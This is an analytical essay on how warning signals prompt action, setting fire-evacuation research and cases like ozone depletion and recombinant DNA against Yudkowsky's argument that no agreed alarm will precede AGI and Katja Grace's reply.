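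Forecasters who reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence will miss more storms and give people less time to react. The same conflict between early and convincing signals arises with AI. Simmons told the Monitor that having fewer false alarms could be worth these drawbacks. People may also tolerate a 75% false-alarm rate for tornadoes because taking shelter is usually only a small inconvenience. We should not expect them to be as patient if they repeatedly had to shut down a business in response to a warning.

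### What drills add

As the earlier example with invented numbers showed, people will all leave a room when a bell rings only if they expect one another to leave. They have good reason to expect this if they saw the same people walk out during the last drill. A drill also settles in advance what to do when the bell rings, so nobody has to defend a personal judgment about how serious the danger is.

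For this reason, Proulx and Richardson advise in *Evacuation* that a building should have a fire safety plan before anyone moves in and every new tenant should receive a copy.

Many real drills teach less than this. Two-thirds of the World Trade Center survivors had taken part in at least one drill in the previous 12 months. Nearly all of them had learned where the nearest stairwell was, but about four in five had not gone into it during a drill, and half of all survivors had never used a stairwell in the towers before that day. New York's fire code prohibited employers from requiring people to enter the stairs in a drill. About 70% of survivors said they knew the evacuation procedure, but their descriptions of it varied widely. *Occupant Behavior and Evacuation during the Chicago Cook County Administration Building Fire* (Proulx and Reid, 2006) reports a similar gap after a 2003 fire that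 killed six people. Of the occupants who answered a survey, 85% had received fire safety training, but only 20% understood the evacuation procedure.

Training can also make people depend on a step that fails. On one floor of the north tower, people went into the hallway to wait for instructions, as the procedure required. Staff in the lobby were trying to announce an evacuation, but the attack had wrecked communications equipment on the 22nd floor, and the announcements probably never reached anyone.

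Most survivors who had been through drills said the training helped them (66% in the north tower and 60% in the south). These are only survivors' opinions, so we can't use them to estimate how much faster trained people left than untrained people. The argument for drills therefore rests partly on reasoning about what an unfamiliar signal could achieve without drills.

### Conditions for an effective alarm

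The research on fires and storms suggests that an alarm works best under these conditions:

- People recognise the signal and already know what they are supposed to do.
- Someone has the authority to sound it and is willing to do so before the danger is certain.
- A source that people trust confirms it, and no other authority contradicts it.
- Each person expects the others to respond.
- The response is cheap enough that people will repeat it after a false alarm.
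- Enough time remains for people to check the warning with one another and still act.

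## The case that no agreed sign will come before AGI

A fire alarm works partly because people agreed in advance what it means. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that no event will serve as an agreed warning of AGI. He was answering people who thought AGI was too distant for useful work yet on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend. They proposed to start when some event showed that AGI was coming. Yudkowsky thought that nobody had specified this event and that it would never happen.

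He expected evidence, like smoke under a door, but he thought people would always be able to argue about what it meant. The evidence would therefore never create common knowledge that it was time to act and that nobody would look foolish for acting.

Yudkowsky also thought it would be wrong to wait even if a sign were coming. He used an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers spot an alien spaceship that will land in thirty years. People would start thinking about it that day. If someone proposed doing nothing yet, others would ask for a schedule of what to do and when, and if he had none, they would conclude that he was procrastinating. The comparison makes Yudkowsky's case look stronger than it is, because the astronomers know that the aliens exist and when they will land. But it is reasonable to ask for a schedule even when the date is uncertain. Someone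 who wants to wait should be able to say what she is waiting for, how much time it would leave and what she would do then.

### The fear of looking foolish

Yudkowsky began with the smoke experiment. He argued that smoke is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, and he could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. Yet he thought people hesitate when they see smoke and leave readily when an alarm rings. If they hesitated because they doubted there was a fire, they should hesitate more when they hear an alarm. He concluded that people think they are unsure about the fire when they are actually worried about what others will think of them.

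The evacuation studies show that people respond to alarms less readily than this argument assumes. One reader of the essay replied that they found alarms less convincing than smoke and so normally ignored them. This weakens Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms but makes his conclusion about AI more plausible. If people want confirmation of a bell with a fixed meaning, they will want much more confirmation of an ambiguous research result.

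Yudkowsky offers a test for someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years but feels too unsure to act. She should imagine that everyone else on Earth shares her estimate and agrees on the right policy. If she would then feel comfortable with that policy, he says, her hesitation is not really about the timing.

The test can mislead, because universal agreement would give her a good reason to trust her estimate. Many policies also work only if other people join in. The test is fairer for things one person can usefully do without anyone's cooperation, such as the alignment research Yudkowsky had in mind.

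### Why each feat can be explained away

People who work in AI often complain that critics move the goalposts by no longer calling something intelligence once a machine can do it. Yudkowsky thinks the critics have a point, because nobody knows in advance how much general ability a task requires or whether a shortcut will do instead.

Suppose researchers list ten feats that they believe are equally hard. Some will be easier than they think and some harder. The first one a machine manages will probably be one whose difficulty they overestimated, because it needed the least progress. Its success shows partly that computers have improved and partly that the feat was easier than it looked. A sceptic can always attribute the whole result to the feat being easier, and will often be largely right.

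Yudkowsky's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Some people had expected that this would require progress towards AGI. But Deep Blue used techniques that did not easily generalise to other problems, so Yudkowsky thought its victory mostly revealed something about chess.

He thought AlphaGo was different because it seemed to apply fairly general methods to the special case of Go. Its success suggested to him that existing techniques would go further than expected. He also became less impressed by the human brain, since he would have expected any hard-to-match general ability to show up in the way people play Go. But he did not claim to know that AlphaGo meant AGI was within ten years. If we could watch a thousand planets develop AI, we might learn how long AGI usually takes to follow a computer Go champion, but we have only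 one planet to observe. Anyone could also still argue publicly that Go had turned out to be easier than people thought.

Readers disagreed about whether AlphaGo's victory was a warning sign. Yudkowsky had written that people used to name Go as something we would see shortly before the end. One commenter asked who had said so, and could recall only predictions that a Go victory was at least ten years off. Another had kept Go on a list of such signs and was far more worried after AlphaGo won.

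The selection argument has a limit that Yudkowsky does not discuss. It gets weaker as machines achieve more of the feats on a list. Once they have managed nine of the ten, a sceptic has to claim that researchers overestimated the difficulty of nearly every feat. If a single system performs all nine, the sceptic can't explain them by a separate shortcut for each. A long run of feats could therefore be strong evidence even though each one is easy to dismiss. Yudkowsky's claim could still hold, because there might never be a moment during such a run when everyone could see that the case was complete.

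### Three tests that come too late

According to Yudkowsky, leading researchers had already published the conditions that would convince them AGI was near, and none of these could serve as an alarm.

- **They can see how to build AGI with the tools they have.** People who can see this are nearly ready to build it, and researchers outside the leading project may not see it even then.
- **Their own work no longer feels difficult.** Companies pay their best engineers to do things that are barely possible, so work at the frontier will feel difficult however far the field has advanced.
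- **An AI impresses them in ways that still seem magical.** Researchers are not impressed by abilities they know how to engineer. They want an AI that seems smart in conversation, which Yudkowsky equated with an AI that is already AGI.

He was probably wrong to equate these two things. Years later, a reader observed that ChatGPT seemed pretty smart in conversation and asked whether that made it AGI. If it did not, an AI can pass this test before AGI exists, so passing it could in principle have been a timely sign. But the sign would still have failed as an alarm if people could not agree on what it meant.

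### What Wright and Fermi really said

Yudkowsky argues that when the outward signs are ambiguous, even the people closest to the work may not be able to tell everyone else that AGI is near, because inventors have failed to see their own breakthroughs coming. He gives two examples, but both are less clear than he makes them sound.

He writes that Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and that they flew two years later. The evidence appears to be Wright's own account in a speech to the Aéro Club de France on 5 November 1908, excerpted in the online collection Great Aviation Quotes. Wright said the error had shocked him so much that he had avoided all predictions since.

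Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, points out that Wright may have invented or embellished a story that made his achievement more remarkable. Or he may have accurately remembered a moment of frustration that he never meant as a forecast. In a letter from May 1900, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)*, he described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man", which gives some support to the idea that he was only frustrated. He could have lost that belief by 1901, but he kept working on the problem, which would be odd for someone who firmly expected flight to take another fifty years.

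The other example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who oversaw the first nuclear chain reaction in 1942. Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain one. The story comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the chain reaction some years earlier. Early in 1939, soon after learning of the discovery of nuclear fission, Szilard sent Fermi a message that a chain reaction might be possible and that physicists should keep this secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Szilard and a colleague, Isidor Rabi, asked what he meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if they might die of it.

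A 10% chance of success is the same estimate as 90% confidence in failure, but it sounds much less dogmatic. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the 10% figure in telling the story. Aird notes that Fermi may have been a good but unlucky forecaster, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Fermi also tested the idea quickly, and by that spring his experiments and Szilard's had both detected the neutrons that a chain reaction would need. Yudkowsky believed that Fermi had later put nuclear power fifty years away, but admitted that he had not kept the citation.

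A reader of Aird's post replied that Fermi's private estimate hardly matters if he describes it to others as a remote possibility. The public can't distinguish an expert who means 10% from one who means one in a million, so it learns very little from what experts say. This seems right, and it makes Fermi's example one of bad communication more than bad forecasting.

Szilard's conduct supports Yudkowsky's argument better than anything Fermi said. On 21 December 1938, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction because he could not make the process work. He learned of fission within weeks and reinstated the patent in January. Perhaps nobody had thought harder about the chain reaction, yet he gave up on it just before it became plausible.

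Szilard's dispute with Fermi also shows that experts with the same evidence can disagree about a sign. Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

### How much a few bad forecasts prove

Aird's more general objection is that people who look for failed forecasts will find some whether experts are usually right or usually wrong. Yudkowsky, Russell and the philosopher Toby Ord all wanted to show that experts can be badly wrong about new technology, and they all drew on the same few stories. Finding four such failures is weak evidence of how often experts fail. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that even hand-picked cases are informative if they come from a small enough set. If history contains only 100 technologies as important as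 flight and nuclear weapons, and those two surprised almost everyone, the chance that the next one will also surprise almost everyone is at least about 2%. That is enough to justify some precautions, but it doesn't show that surprise is normal.

In an early comment on the essay, a MIRI researcher explained why even a perfect forecaster could look like Wright. A person who rolls a 20-sided die until she gets a 1 should expect to need 20 rolls. After any number of failures she should still expect to need 20 more, even just before the roll that succeeds. She has made no mistake, because the earlier rolls contain no information about the next one.

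If AGI had a 5% chance of arriving each year, a good forecaster would similarly expect to wait 20 years, right up to the year it arrived. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that a breakthrough can look equally far off whether it is decades away or imminent, and it means an inventor could be surprised without having reasoned badly. But the forecaster should not be confident that the wait will be long, since she would give AGI about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and only an 8% chance of taking more than fifty. Someone who expects a wait of decades because she doesn't know how to build AGI cannot use the die example to justify ruling out the next few years.

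Other readers objected that AI development is unlike rolling a die, because people can study it and learn how far it has to go. Whether they can is the main point of disagreement. In the die analogy, nothing observable changes before the breakthrough. Yudkowsky uses historical cases to argue that our world is close to this, but there are too few cases to show how close.

A commenter in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a MetaFilter discussion of the essay, complained that AI had the opposite record, having been "ten years away" for longer than the commenter had been alive. This is a good objection to anyone who claims to know that AGI is close, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky, who accepts that forecasters have erred in both directions and thinks that disappointed hopes are one reason researchers will resist the next claim that AGI is near.

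### Peak knowledge and future tools

A breakthrough happens when the best-informed researchers can make it, whatever the average researcher knows. Yudkowsky thinks most experts forget this and judge how far away AGI is by how hard it would be for them to build. Three months before Fermi produced a nuclear chain reaction, he no longer thought it was impossible. But a physicist outside his project could still have thought it was decades away while the reactor was running at the University of Chicago.

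The nuclear comparison depends on wartime secrecy. Aird noted that even Harry Truman learned of the bomb project only after he became president, whereas AI research in 2020 was mostly open. Kokotajlo replied that the field would probably have closed by the time the decisive advances came, which is when openness matters.

Sarah Constantin, who worked on applications of machine learning and thought AGI was further off than Yudkowsky did, made a different objection in the comments on his essay. She argued that seeing no sign of a secret breakthrough is weak evidence that there isn't one. Published research disappointed her about as often as it impressed her, which she would not expect if much better work were being done in secret.

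Constantin's point is correct, but the effect may be small. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that some laboratory is secretly close to AGI, and an 80% chance that such a laboratory would leave no visible trace. Seeing no trace should then lower her estimate only to about 8%. The reduction would be larger if she thought laboratories were bad at keeping secrets. She later added that she did not disagree with the claim that there would be no fire alarm.

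Yudkowsky also argued that researchers who called AGI distant often described how laborious it was to get anything to work with their current tools. He asked people on Twitter how many years back they would have to go for one graduate student with modern tools to be able to do in a week anything the whole field could do then. The most common answer was five years. He compared the researchers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called the idea of power from atoms "moonshine" in 1933, when splitting atoms meant laboriously bombarding them with particles.

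This is a good reason not to use today's difficulty to estimate how long AGI will take, but it doesn't suggest that AGI is near. Better tools can make known tasks easy without revealing how to do something that nobody can do.

### Experts who fell silent

Yudkowsky describes attending a conference where most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident nobody could manage in the next two years. After a silence, two panellists gave tentative answers. One was a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other concerned Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. AI systems were then getting 50% to 60% right, and the panellist was confident they would not reach 80% or 90% within two years. A few months later, a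 new result reached about 70%.

Yudkowsky concluded that the panellists had no real model of future progress. He argued that if they could rule out AGI for decades, they should have been able to list many lesser advances that would not happen within two years. He thought they fell silent because his question made them start forecasting, whereas before they had been saying what their audience considered sensible.

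The anecdote is suggestive, but the panellists may have been silent for other reasons. They had to risk their reputations on the spot, in front of Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, who Yudkowsky joked would do whatever they named. Yudkowsky's question also required them to name the easiest thing that was still out of reach, so they had to know where the limit of what is possible lay. A question about AGI doesn't require that, just as someone can be sure that a distant mountain is more than a day's walk away without knowing exactly how far she could walk. One reader similarly argued that being unable to make short-term predictions makes long-term ones worse but not meaningless.

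Yudkowsky's other evidence is a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 352 researchers who had presented work at two major machine-learning conferences. Grace's team asked some of them when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance only after 121 years. The team asked a randomly chosen group the same question about every task instead of every occupation, and that group's combined forecast reached 50% after 44 years.

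The survey's answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation of occupations should come no later than full automation of tasks, but the survey's forecast for occupations was 77 years later. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that researchers were making up numbers that seemed respectable.

A commenter on the essay proposed a more ordinary explanation for the gap, and another confirmed the facts behind it. Before the question about all occupations, researchers had given dates for four particular occupations and then for one that they expected machines to take over especially late. Having put that one far in the future, they had to put "all occupations" later still to be consistent. This could explain much of the gap without any concern for respectability, but it does not make the forecasts more reliable. If a few preliminary questions can move the answer by decades,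 neither date is a sound basis for deciding when to act. The first commenter also thought the gap was strong evidence that respondents had not thought for even five minutes before answering.

Constantin admitted to the same problem. She wrote that when people pressed her for dates, her guesses were inconsistent with each other.

### The law of continued failure

Yudkowsky also doubts that a clearer sign would help. He proposes a "law of continued failure", according to which an institution that is failing badly and obviously will not become competent after the next shock. His example is a country that protects everyone's bank accounts with a nine-digit number stored as plain text. He expects that it won't fix the system even after thieves steal a hundred million of the numbers, because a country able to respond well would not have set it up that way. Likewise, he thinks authorities who would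 ignore aliens due in thirty years won't start reasoning well when they get an uncertain sign that the aliens may arrive in five.

The law of continued failure fits awkwardly with his account of the smoke-filled room. In that account, people understand the danger well enough and need only an excuse to leave, so a real alarm would save them. The law implies that they would mishandle the evacuation even with an alarm. Embarrassment and incompetence could both be obstacles, but they need different remedies, since an agreed signal could relieve only the embarrassment.

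The essay supports the law with examples and general observations about human thinking, not with a study of how institutions respond to shocks. The Montreal Protocol is a possible counterexample, because governments agreed on it just over two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. Yudkowsky could answer that those governments were already doing most things right, since he allows that such institutions may correct themselves. But if we judge an institution's competence by its response, no response could count against the law. To test the law, someone would have to rate institutions before a shock and then see which ones improved.

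He had seen a milder version of the same pattern among MIRI's donors. People who gave one year tended to give again the next, while those who planned to give "next year" often still had the same plan a year later. He therefore advised students who intended to donate later in life to give about $5 every three months, so that they did not get used to postponing. He suggested that people who meant to work on alignment later spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best alignment scheme they could, and publish it even if it was inadequate.

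He concludes that people will feel uncertain about AGI until very near the end and will have to choose whether to act anyway. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay with this passage, in which he warns that those who do not act will at best start too late to help much.

The argument supports some actions more strongly than others. Yudkowsky recommended research, which takes few resources compared with what is at stake and does little harm if AGI is a century away. One reader argued that the date hardly mattered, because the alignment problem looked hard enough to deserve serious effort even with a hundred years to go. Uncertainty about the date is a stronger reason to hesitate over halting AI development than over doing this research.

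### What would count against the argument

The claim that no agreed sign will come before AGI is hard to test, because it can hold despite any amount of evidence, and even widespread alarm, as long as some people still disagree. Complete agreement is rare on any subject, so the claim is almost certainly true if read strictly. But it is not very informative, since an alarm could be useful without persuading everyone. If agreement did come, people could say that AGI had already arrived, because they define it in different ways. A looser reading, that no sign will persuade most of the people whose cooperation matters, is more interesting and could more easily turn out to be false.

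The essay also contains more specific predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

| What Yudkowsky expected | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| No sign short of a working AGI will produce agreement that AGI is ten, five or two years away | Leading researchers, companies and governments agree on such an estimate, and AGI arrives roughly on time |
| If it becomes respectable to say that AGI may be ten years away, this will happen very shortly before AGI arrives | The view becomes respectable and many years pass without AGI |
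| Heads of major AI groups will still be calling it foolish to worry about extinction when AGI is almost complete | Most of them publicly treat the risk as serious before then |
| Any general panic will be unrelated to how close AGI is and will focus on trivial dangers | Public alarm follows real advances and concerns severe harms |
| Anyone who proposes a specific alarm will be followed by someone who proposes a completely different one | Independent proposals settle on similar triggers and responses |
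| People who postpone alignment work until AI is better understood will postpone it again | They start work when the event they were waiting for occurs |

The prediction about the heads of AI groups is the easiest to check because they often publish their views. It is less central than the prediction about agreement, since the heads could all call the danger serious while governments and other researchers still disputed it. Yudkowsky admitted that some future advance might change what people agree on, though he could not see how.

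## The case that societies act without a single alarm

In her 2021 essay "Beyond fire alarms", Katja Grace argues that societies usually come to act on a danger through a long exchange of evidence and opinion, in which a few people speak up early and risk looking foolish. She agrees with Yudkowsky that social pressure makes people slow to act on danger, and she doesn't predict a fire alarm for AGI, but she disputes that people need one. She compares the situation to a world where most people think the earth is flat and nobody likes to disagree. An event that made it undeniable that the earth is round would help, but people could also change their minds without one.

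### Two models compared

She sets out her view next to Yudkowsky's, while allowing that she may have misread him.

| Question | Yudkowsky's answer, as she reads him | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the presence of others do? | People generally fail to act if others might judge their fear, and they mistake this for doubt about the danger | People act less on average, so concern grows more slowly, but it does grow |
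| What changes before AGI arrives? | Very little, and people stay about as uncertain as they are now | The evidence and the public discussion both keep developing |
| How much would an alarm matter? | It would free people to act, and they behave as if one were coming | It would speed things up, but so would many other unlikely events |
| What choice does each person face? | To act while uncertain or wait until it is too late | To decide at what point in a gradual escalation to act |
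| What should she do about the social bias? | Act, because the general inaction does not come from reasonable judgment | Correct her own estimate for the bias and help reduce its effect on others |

The two views lead to different advice. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and decides that her colleagues' calm has made her too relaxed. On Grace's view, she might raise her estimate to 4% and then ask what a 4% risk justifies. The absence of an alarm would not by itself be a reason to act.

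### What a literal alarm does

Grace's first doubt is that people often ignore real alarms. She considers several ways an alarm might still get people out of a building, most of which do not require common knowledge.

People who hear a bell know that the others hear it too, but they still have to judge how seriously to take it. Grace adds that if embarrassment sometimes keeps people in their seats during an alarm, nobody can be certain that everyone knows it is acceptable to leave. This is a good objection to the idea that alarms create common knowledge in the strict sense, but a weaker objection to the idea that they create approximate common knowledge. A person who has seen alarms empty the room 19 times out of 20 can be about 95% confident that the others will go, which was enough in the earlier example. For AI, Grace thinks that a change in the social situation is more likely to produce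 this confidence than a technical advance, because almost any advance worries some people and not others.

An alarm also gives a cautious person something to cite besides her own judgment. When Grace gets up because she smells smoke, she suspects that her friends think she is being foolish, but she expects to seem reasonable if she gets up because an alarm is ringing. Other evidence that she can cite helps in the same way, even if it only partly convinces people, and there is plenty of it about AI. In 2021 she could cite AI's ability to write code and a survey she had helped to run, in which the median machine-learning expert put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at about 5%. She took the survey to show that most researchers see a serious risk. A reader objected that someone can put the chance at 5% without considering the risk serious.

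Grace thinks authority is a large part of why people respond to fire alarms. People in schools and dormitories leave because the institution requires it and staying would mean an argument with the fire brigade. The officials who enforce the rule aren't embarrassed, because they are following a policy written long before the emergency, when being cautious didn't make anyone look frightened. Any powerful institution could do the same for AI. She imagines a university that occasionally panics and makes all its researchers go outside and work on AI risk for a while. The university might know no more about the danger than anyone else, just as a dormitory alarm goes off for burnt toast as well as for fires, but she suggests that random caution may be better than consistently too little.

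When a fire alarm sounds, some people probably leave the building to be cooperative, because they had already decided they would, or because they can't stand the noise. AI could have versions of all of these reasons. A professional body could make it normal for researchers to stop work after certain findings, and companies could commit in advance, as they do with capability thresholds. A regulator could penalize people who ignore a warning, which would give even those who see no danger a reason to comply, much as the noise does.

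She guesses that fire alarms help mainly by alerting people who are asleep or in another part of the building. The only stories she found of alarms saving lives were of this kind, although she admits that people are less likely to tell a story about being freed from embarrassment. She also recalled data suggesting that most people who die in fires are awake, which she could not explain. For AI, the equivalent of alerting these people would be telling officials and the public about test results that only the developer has seen. This seems easier to arrange than common knowledge, because a law can require disclosure even if nobody agrees on what the results mean.

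Grace concludes that these mechanisms all come in degrees and need not arrive together in one event. A reader raised a difficulty that applies to most of them. Nearly everyone has seen a fire and knows how to respond to a fire alarm, but a warning about AGI brings nothing comparable to mind for most people.

### How concern spreads without an alarm

Grace imagines a room without an alarm. One person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and wonders if it is smoke, a third gets up to look, and a fourth mentions the dry grass stored next door. Each remark makes it slightly easier to sound worried, and those who are still worried go and find out more. She thinks people discuss AI in much the same way. Someone who would be embarrassed to predict catastrophe can wonder aloud whether image recognition might be misused, and can say a little more next time if people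 respond well.

The exchange can also reduce concern. Grace was standing in a square in a foreign city with colleagues when they heard a very loud bang. The others joked about it and moved on to other topics, while she kept worrying and secretly looked for news on her phone. She thinks the jokes were a way of testing whether anyone else was worried, and that the more concerned ones relaxed when they heard only more jokes. As in the smoky room, relaxing is sensible only if the people who seem calm have formed their own opinions.

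The outcome may also depend on one or two people. Suppose ten people are in a room, and each will leave only after a certain number of others have. The first will leave on her own, the second will leave once one person has, the third once two have, and so on. The first person leaves, the second follows, and eventually everyone is outside. Now suppose the second person needs two others to leave first instead of one. The first person leaves and nobody follows, although the evidence of fire is the same. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used an example like this in 1978 to show that nearly identical crowds can behave very differently. The example supports Grace's emphasis on the people who act early, but it means that gradual escalation is less reliable than her description suggests.

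### Doubts about shame

Grace describes a "fear shame" hypothesis, in which people suppress caution because they are ashamed of looking afraid. She first found it plausible because she had felt embarrassed to wear a heavy-duty mask during the pandemic when others did not. But she then listed other things that feel hard in the same way yet wouldn't make her look frightened, including wearing a cape in public, correcting a professor's equation, and walking out of a room full of people filling in questionnaires because hundred-dollar bills are falling from the sky.

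She therefore prefers a broader word, "groupstruck", for anyone hampered in any way by the observation of others. Such a person may dislike looking weird, or feel that disagreeing with the group will start a conflict. They may also hesitate to leave the group because leaving implicitly invites the others to follow. That amounts to claiming enough status to lead them, and everyone will see the claim fail if nobody follows.

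These explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose the person who wants to leave the smoky room first announces that she is going outside because she is unreasonably cautious. Saying this should make leaving harder if she is ashamed of fear, but easier if she is worried about seeming to give orders, because the others would know they need not follow. Grace's intuition is that it would make leaving easier. That is not much evidence, but psychologists could run the experiment.

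Grace also asked people on Twitter whether they more often feared judgment for taking precautions or for failing to take them. Fear of being judged for caution was more common, but a decent fraction reported the reverse. The respondents were whoever happened to see the question, so the result mainly shows that people feel both pressures. Overall, she guesses that the pressure against showing fear is somewhat stronger.

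### When concern becomes a political side

Many people loudly express fears for which there is very little evidence, which counts against the view that fear is shameful. Grace suggests that people mostly care about criticism from their own community, and that concerns often become signs of which community someone belongs to. Once one political side has adopted a fear, its members win approval by expressing it and can dismiss the other side's mockery, and some may even be embarrassed if they don't express it strongly enough.

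Grace suspects that this often grows out of the first stage. One person leaves the smoky building, a few join her, and they begin to enjoy each other's company and look down on the people inside. Anyone deciding whether to leave is then choosing between two groups and no longer has to stand alone. This helps the concern spread at first, but Grace thinks it may make it harder for everyone to join in the end.

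Both effects matter for AI. If worrying about AI became a mark of one political party, millions of people might adopt the worry, and millions of others might reject it, without examining the evidence. This could help pass a law that needs only a majority, but it probably wouldn't help an international agreement or any agreement that has to survive a change of government.

### What might free people to act

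Grace offers more than a dozen remedies, many of them taken from the parts of fire alarms that seem to work.

- **Wardens.** A company could give someone the job of watching over the safety analysis of its projects, with the authority to order people to put a project down.
- **Rules made from a distance.** Companies and governments could write cautious rules for AI well before an emergency, as universities do for fires.
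- **Small groups.** Five people can find out that they are all worried more easily than five hundred can. An organiser who expects people to be afraid to dissent could have them talk in pairs before they speak to the room.
- **Citable evidence.** A survey of experts or an agreed measurement lets someone justify her caution without asking others to trust her instincts.

She also advises people to practise voicing slightly embarrassing concerns and to respond kindly when others do, even if the concerns sound wrong.

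She presents these as untested ideas that might work. The evidence from the World Trade Center favours small groups more than wardens, since survivors more often got help from co-workers. A weakness of making rules from a distance is that, with a new technology, the rule-makers have to guess what the danger will look like. A warden needs the power to overrule more senior people, which a company under competitive pressure may be reluctant to grant.

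### Four dangers and when people acted

Grace backs her view with brief notes on past dangers, some of which she says she knew little about. Histories of these cases support her claim that action doesn't need universal agreement, but they give less reason to expect that action will come in time.

| Danger | First clear warning | Agreement among experts | Main early action | Was it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
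| Ozone depletion | 1974 | Strong in the US by 1976, wider by the mid-1980s | Some aerosol bans by 1978, global treaty in 1987 | In time to avoid the worst, but not the ozone hole |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | Never complete, but enough for a pause by 1974 | Moratorium in 1974, conference in 1975 | Yes, though the danger proved close to nonexistent |
| Climate change | 1897 | Growing through the 1980s | Framework treaty in 1992 | Not in time to prevent substantial warming |
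| Covid-19 | December 2019 | Widespread by March 2020, with disputes over the response | Lockdowns from January to March 2020 | Not in time to prevent a pandemic |

### Ozone

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The warning drew little immediate reaction, according to *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021). Later that year the two chemists called for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hairspray. Consumers then boycotted these products, and the United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries phased out CFCs as propellants. The US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the hypothesis in 1976. Grace compares this sequence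 to someone who smells smoke, finds a fire and comes back to tell her friends.

The response then slowed. Cosmetic and convenience aerosols made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, so the bans covered an important use, but most countries did not adopt similar ones. *Ozone and CFC's*, a chronology on the University of Leicester's website, lists only a 1979 voluntary agreement to limit production in the European Community. Over the following decade, growth in other uses cancelled out the effect of the early bans.

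In March 1985, governments agreed to the Vienna Convention, a framework for a later treaty. That May, Joe Farman and two colleagues reported an unexpected hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it has since ended almost 99% of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals.

The order of events supports Grace, since diplomats had built the framework before the public knew about the ozone hole. But binding worldwide limits came only afterwards, so a defender of Yudkowsky can say that gradual persuasion needed a shock to produce them. Scientists had also become more confident in the meantime, and we can't tell from one case how much each factor contributed.

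Whether the world acted in time depends on the standard. Without the Protocol, the ozone layer would have been severely depleted across the globe by the middle of this century. Willi and colleagues also calculated that if countries had begun replacing CFCs in 1975, with technology available then or soon after, the hole would have been smaller and the ozone layer would have recovered sooner. Delay mattered because the main CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 50 to 100 years. Willi and colleagues do not call the delay unreasonable, since the science was still uncertain in 1974 and researchers did not expect noticeable depletion until the middle of this century. The hole appeared decades earlier. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited the prospect of a solution to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

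Ozone was also an easy problem in one respect, because the substitutes for CFCs turned out to be so cheap that few consumers noticed the change. Companies and governments would notice giving up advanced AI, so a treaty on AI might take longer than the 13 years needed for the one on CFCs, or might never be reached.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists acted faster when they became worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to combine genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with bacterial genes. Yi (2025) traces the alarm to a proposal by Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz to put such combinations into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 another scientist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* part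 of the work that autumn.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how uncomfortable it could be to raise such concerns. Andrew Lewis, a young government scientist, was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients acknowledged the possible hazards. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, approached him at a meeting and listed ways to force him to hand them over. Lewis supplied the samples a month later but kept pressing for written safety agreements, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where he worked, eventually adopted such precautions.

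In June 1973, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire heard about a much easier way to join DNA from different sources. Two of them asked the chairs for time to discuss the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, those present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee. Paul Berg led it, and in July 1974 the committee called on scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments. About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on how the research could resume.

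The Asilomar moratorium is the best case for Grace's view, because scientists paused promising work without an accident or even evidence that one was likely. Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that everyone appears to have obeyed the moratorium. The scientists didn't need complete agreement to act. Watson signed the call for a moratorium but soon changed his mind, and he and at least two other eminent scientists voted against the organisers' document at Asilomar.

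The case is less encouraging as a guide to AI. The field was small, its leaders were among the people who were worried, and NIH could make safety rules a condition of funding. Scientists were also responding to experiments they could already do, not to dangers more than 15 years away. They paused only some experiments, and only for a limited time. Grace was unsure whether they would have accepted an indefinite halt, because many of them strongly wanted to continue and strongly believed that nobody should constrain science.

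We also don't know how well the precautions would have worked, since recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe. Grace gives an example in which dangerous organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the chance. This halves the harm if the organisms cause stomach aches, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, it delays that by only about a month.

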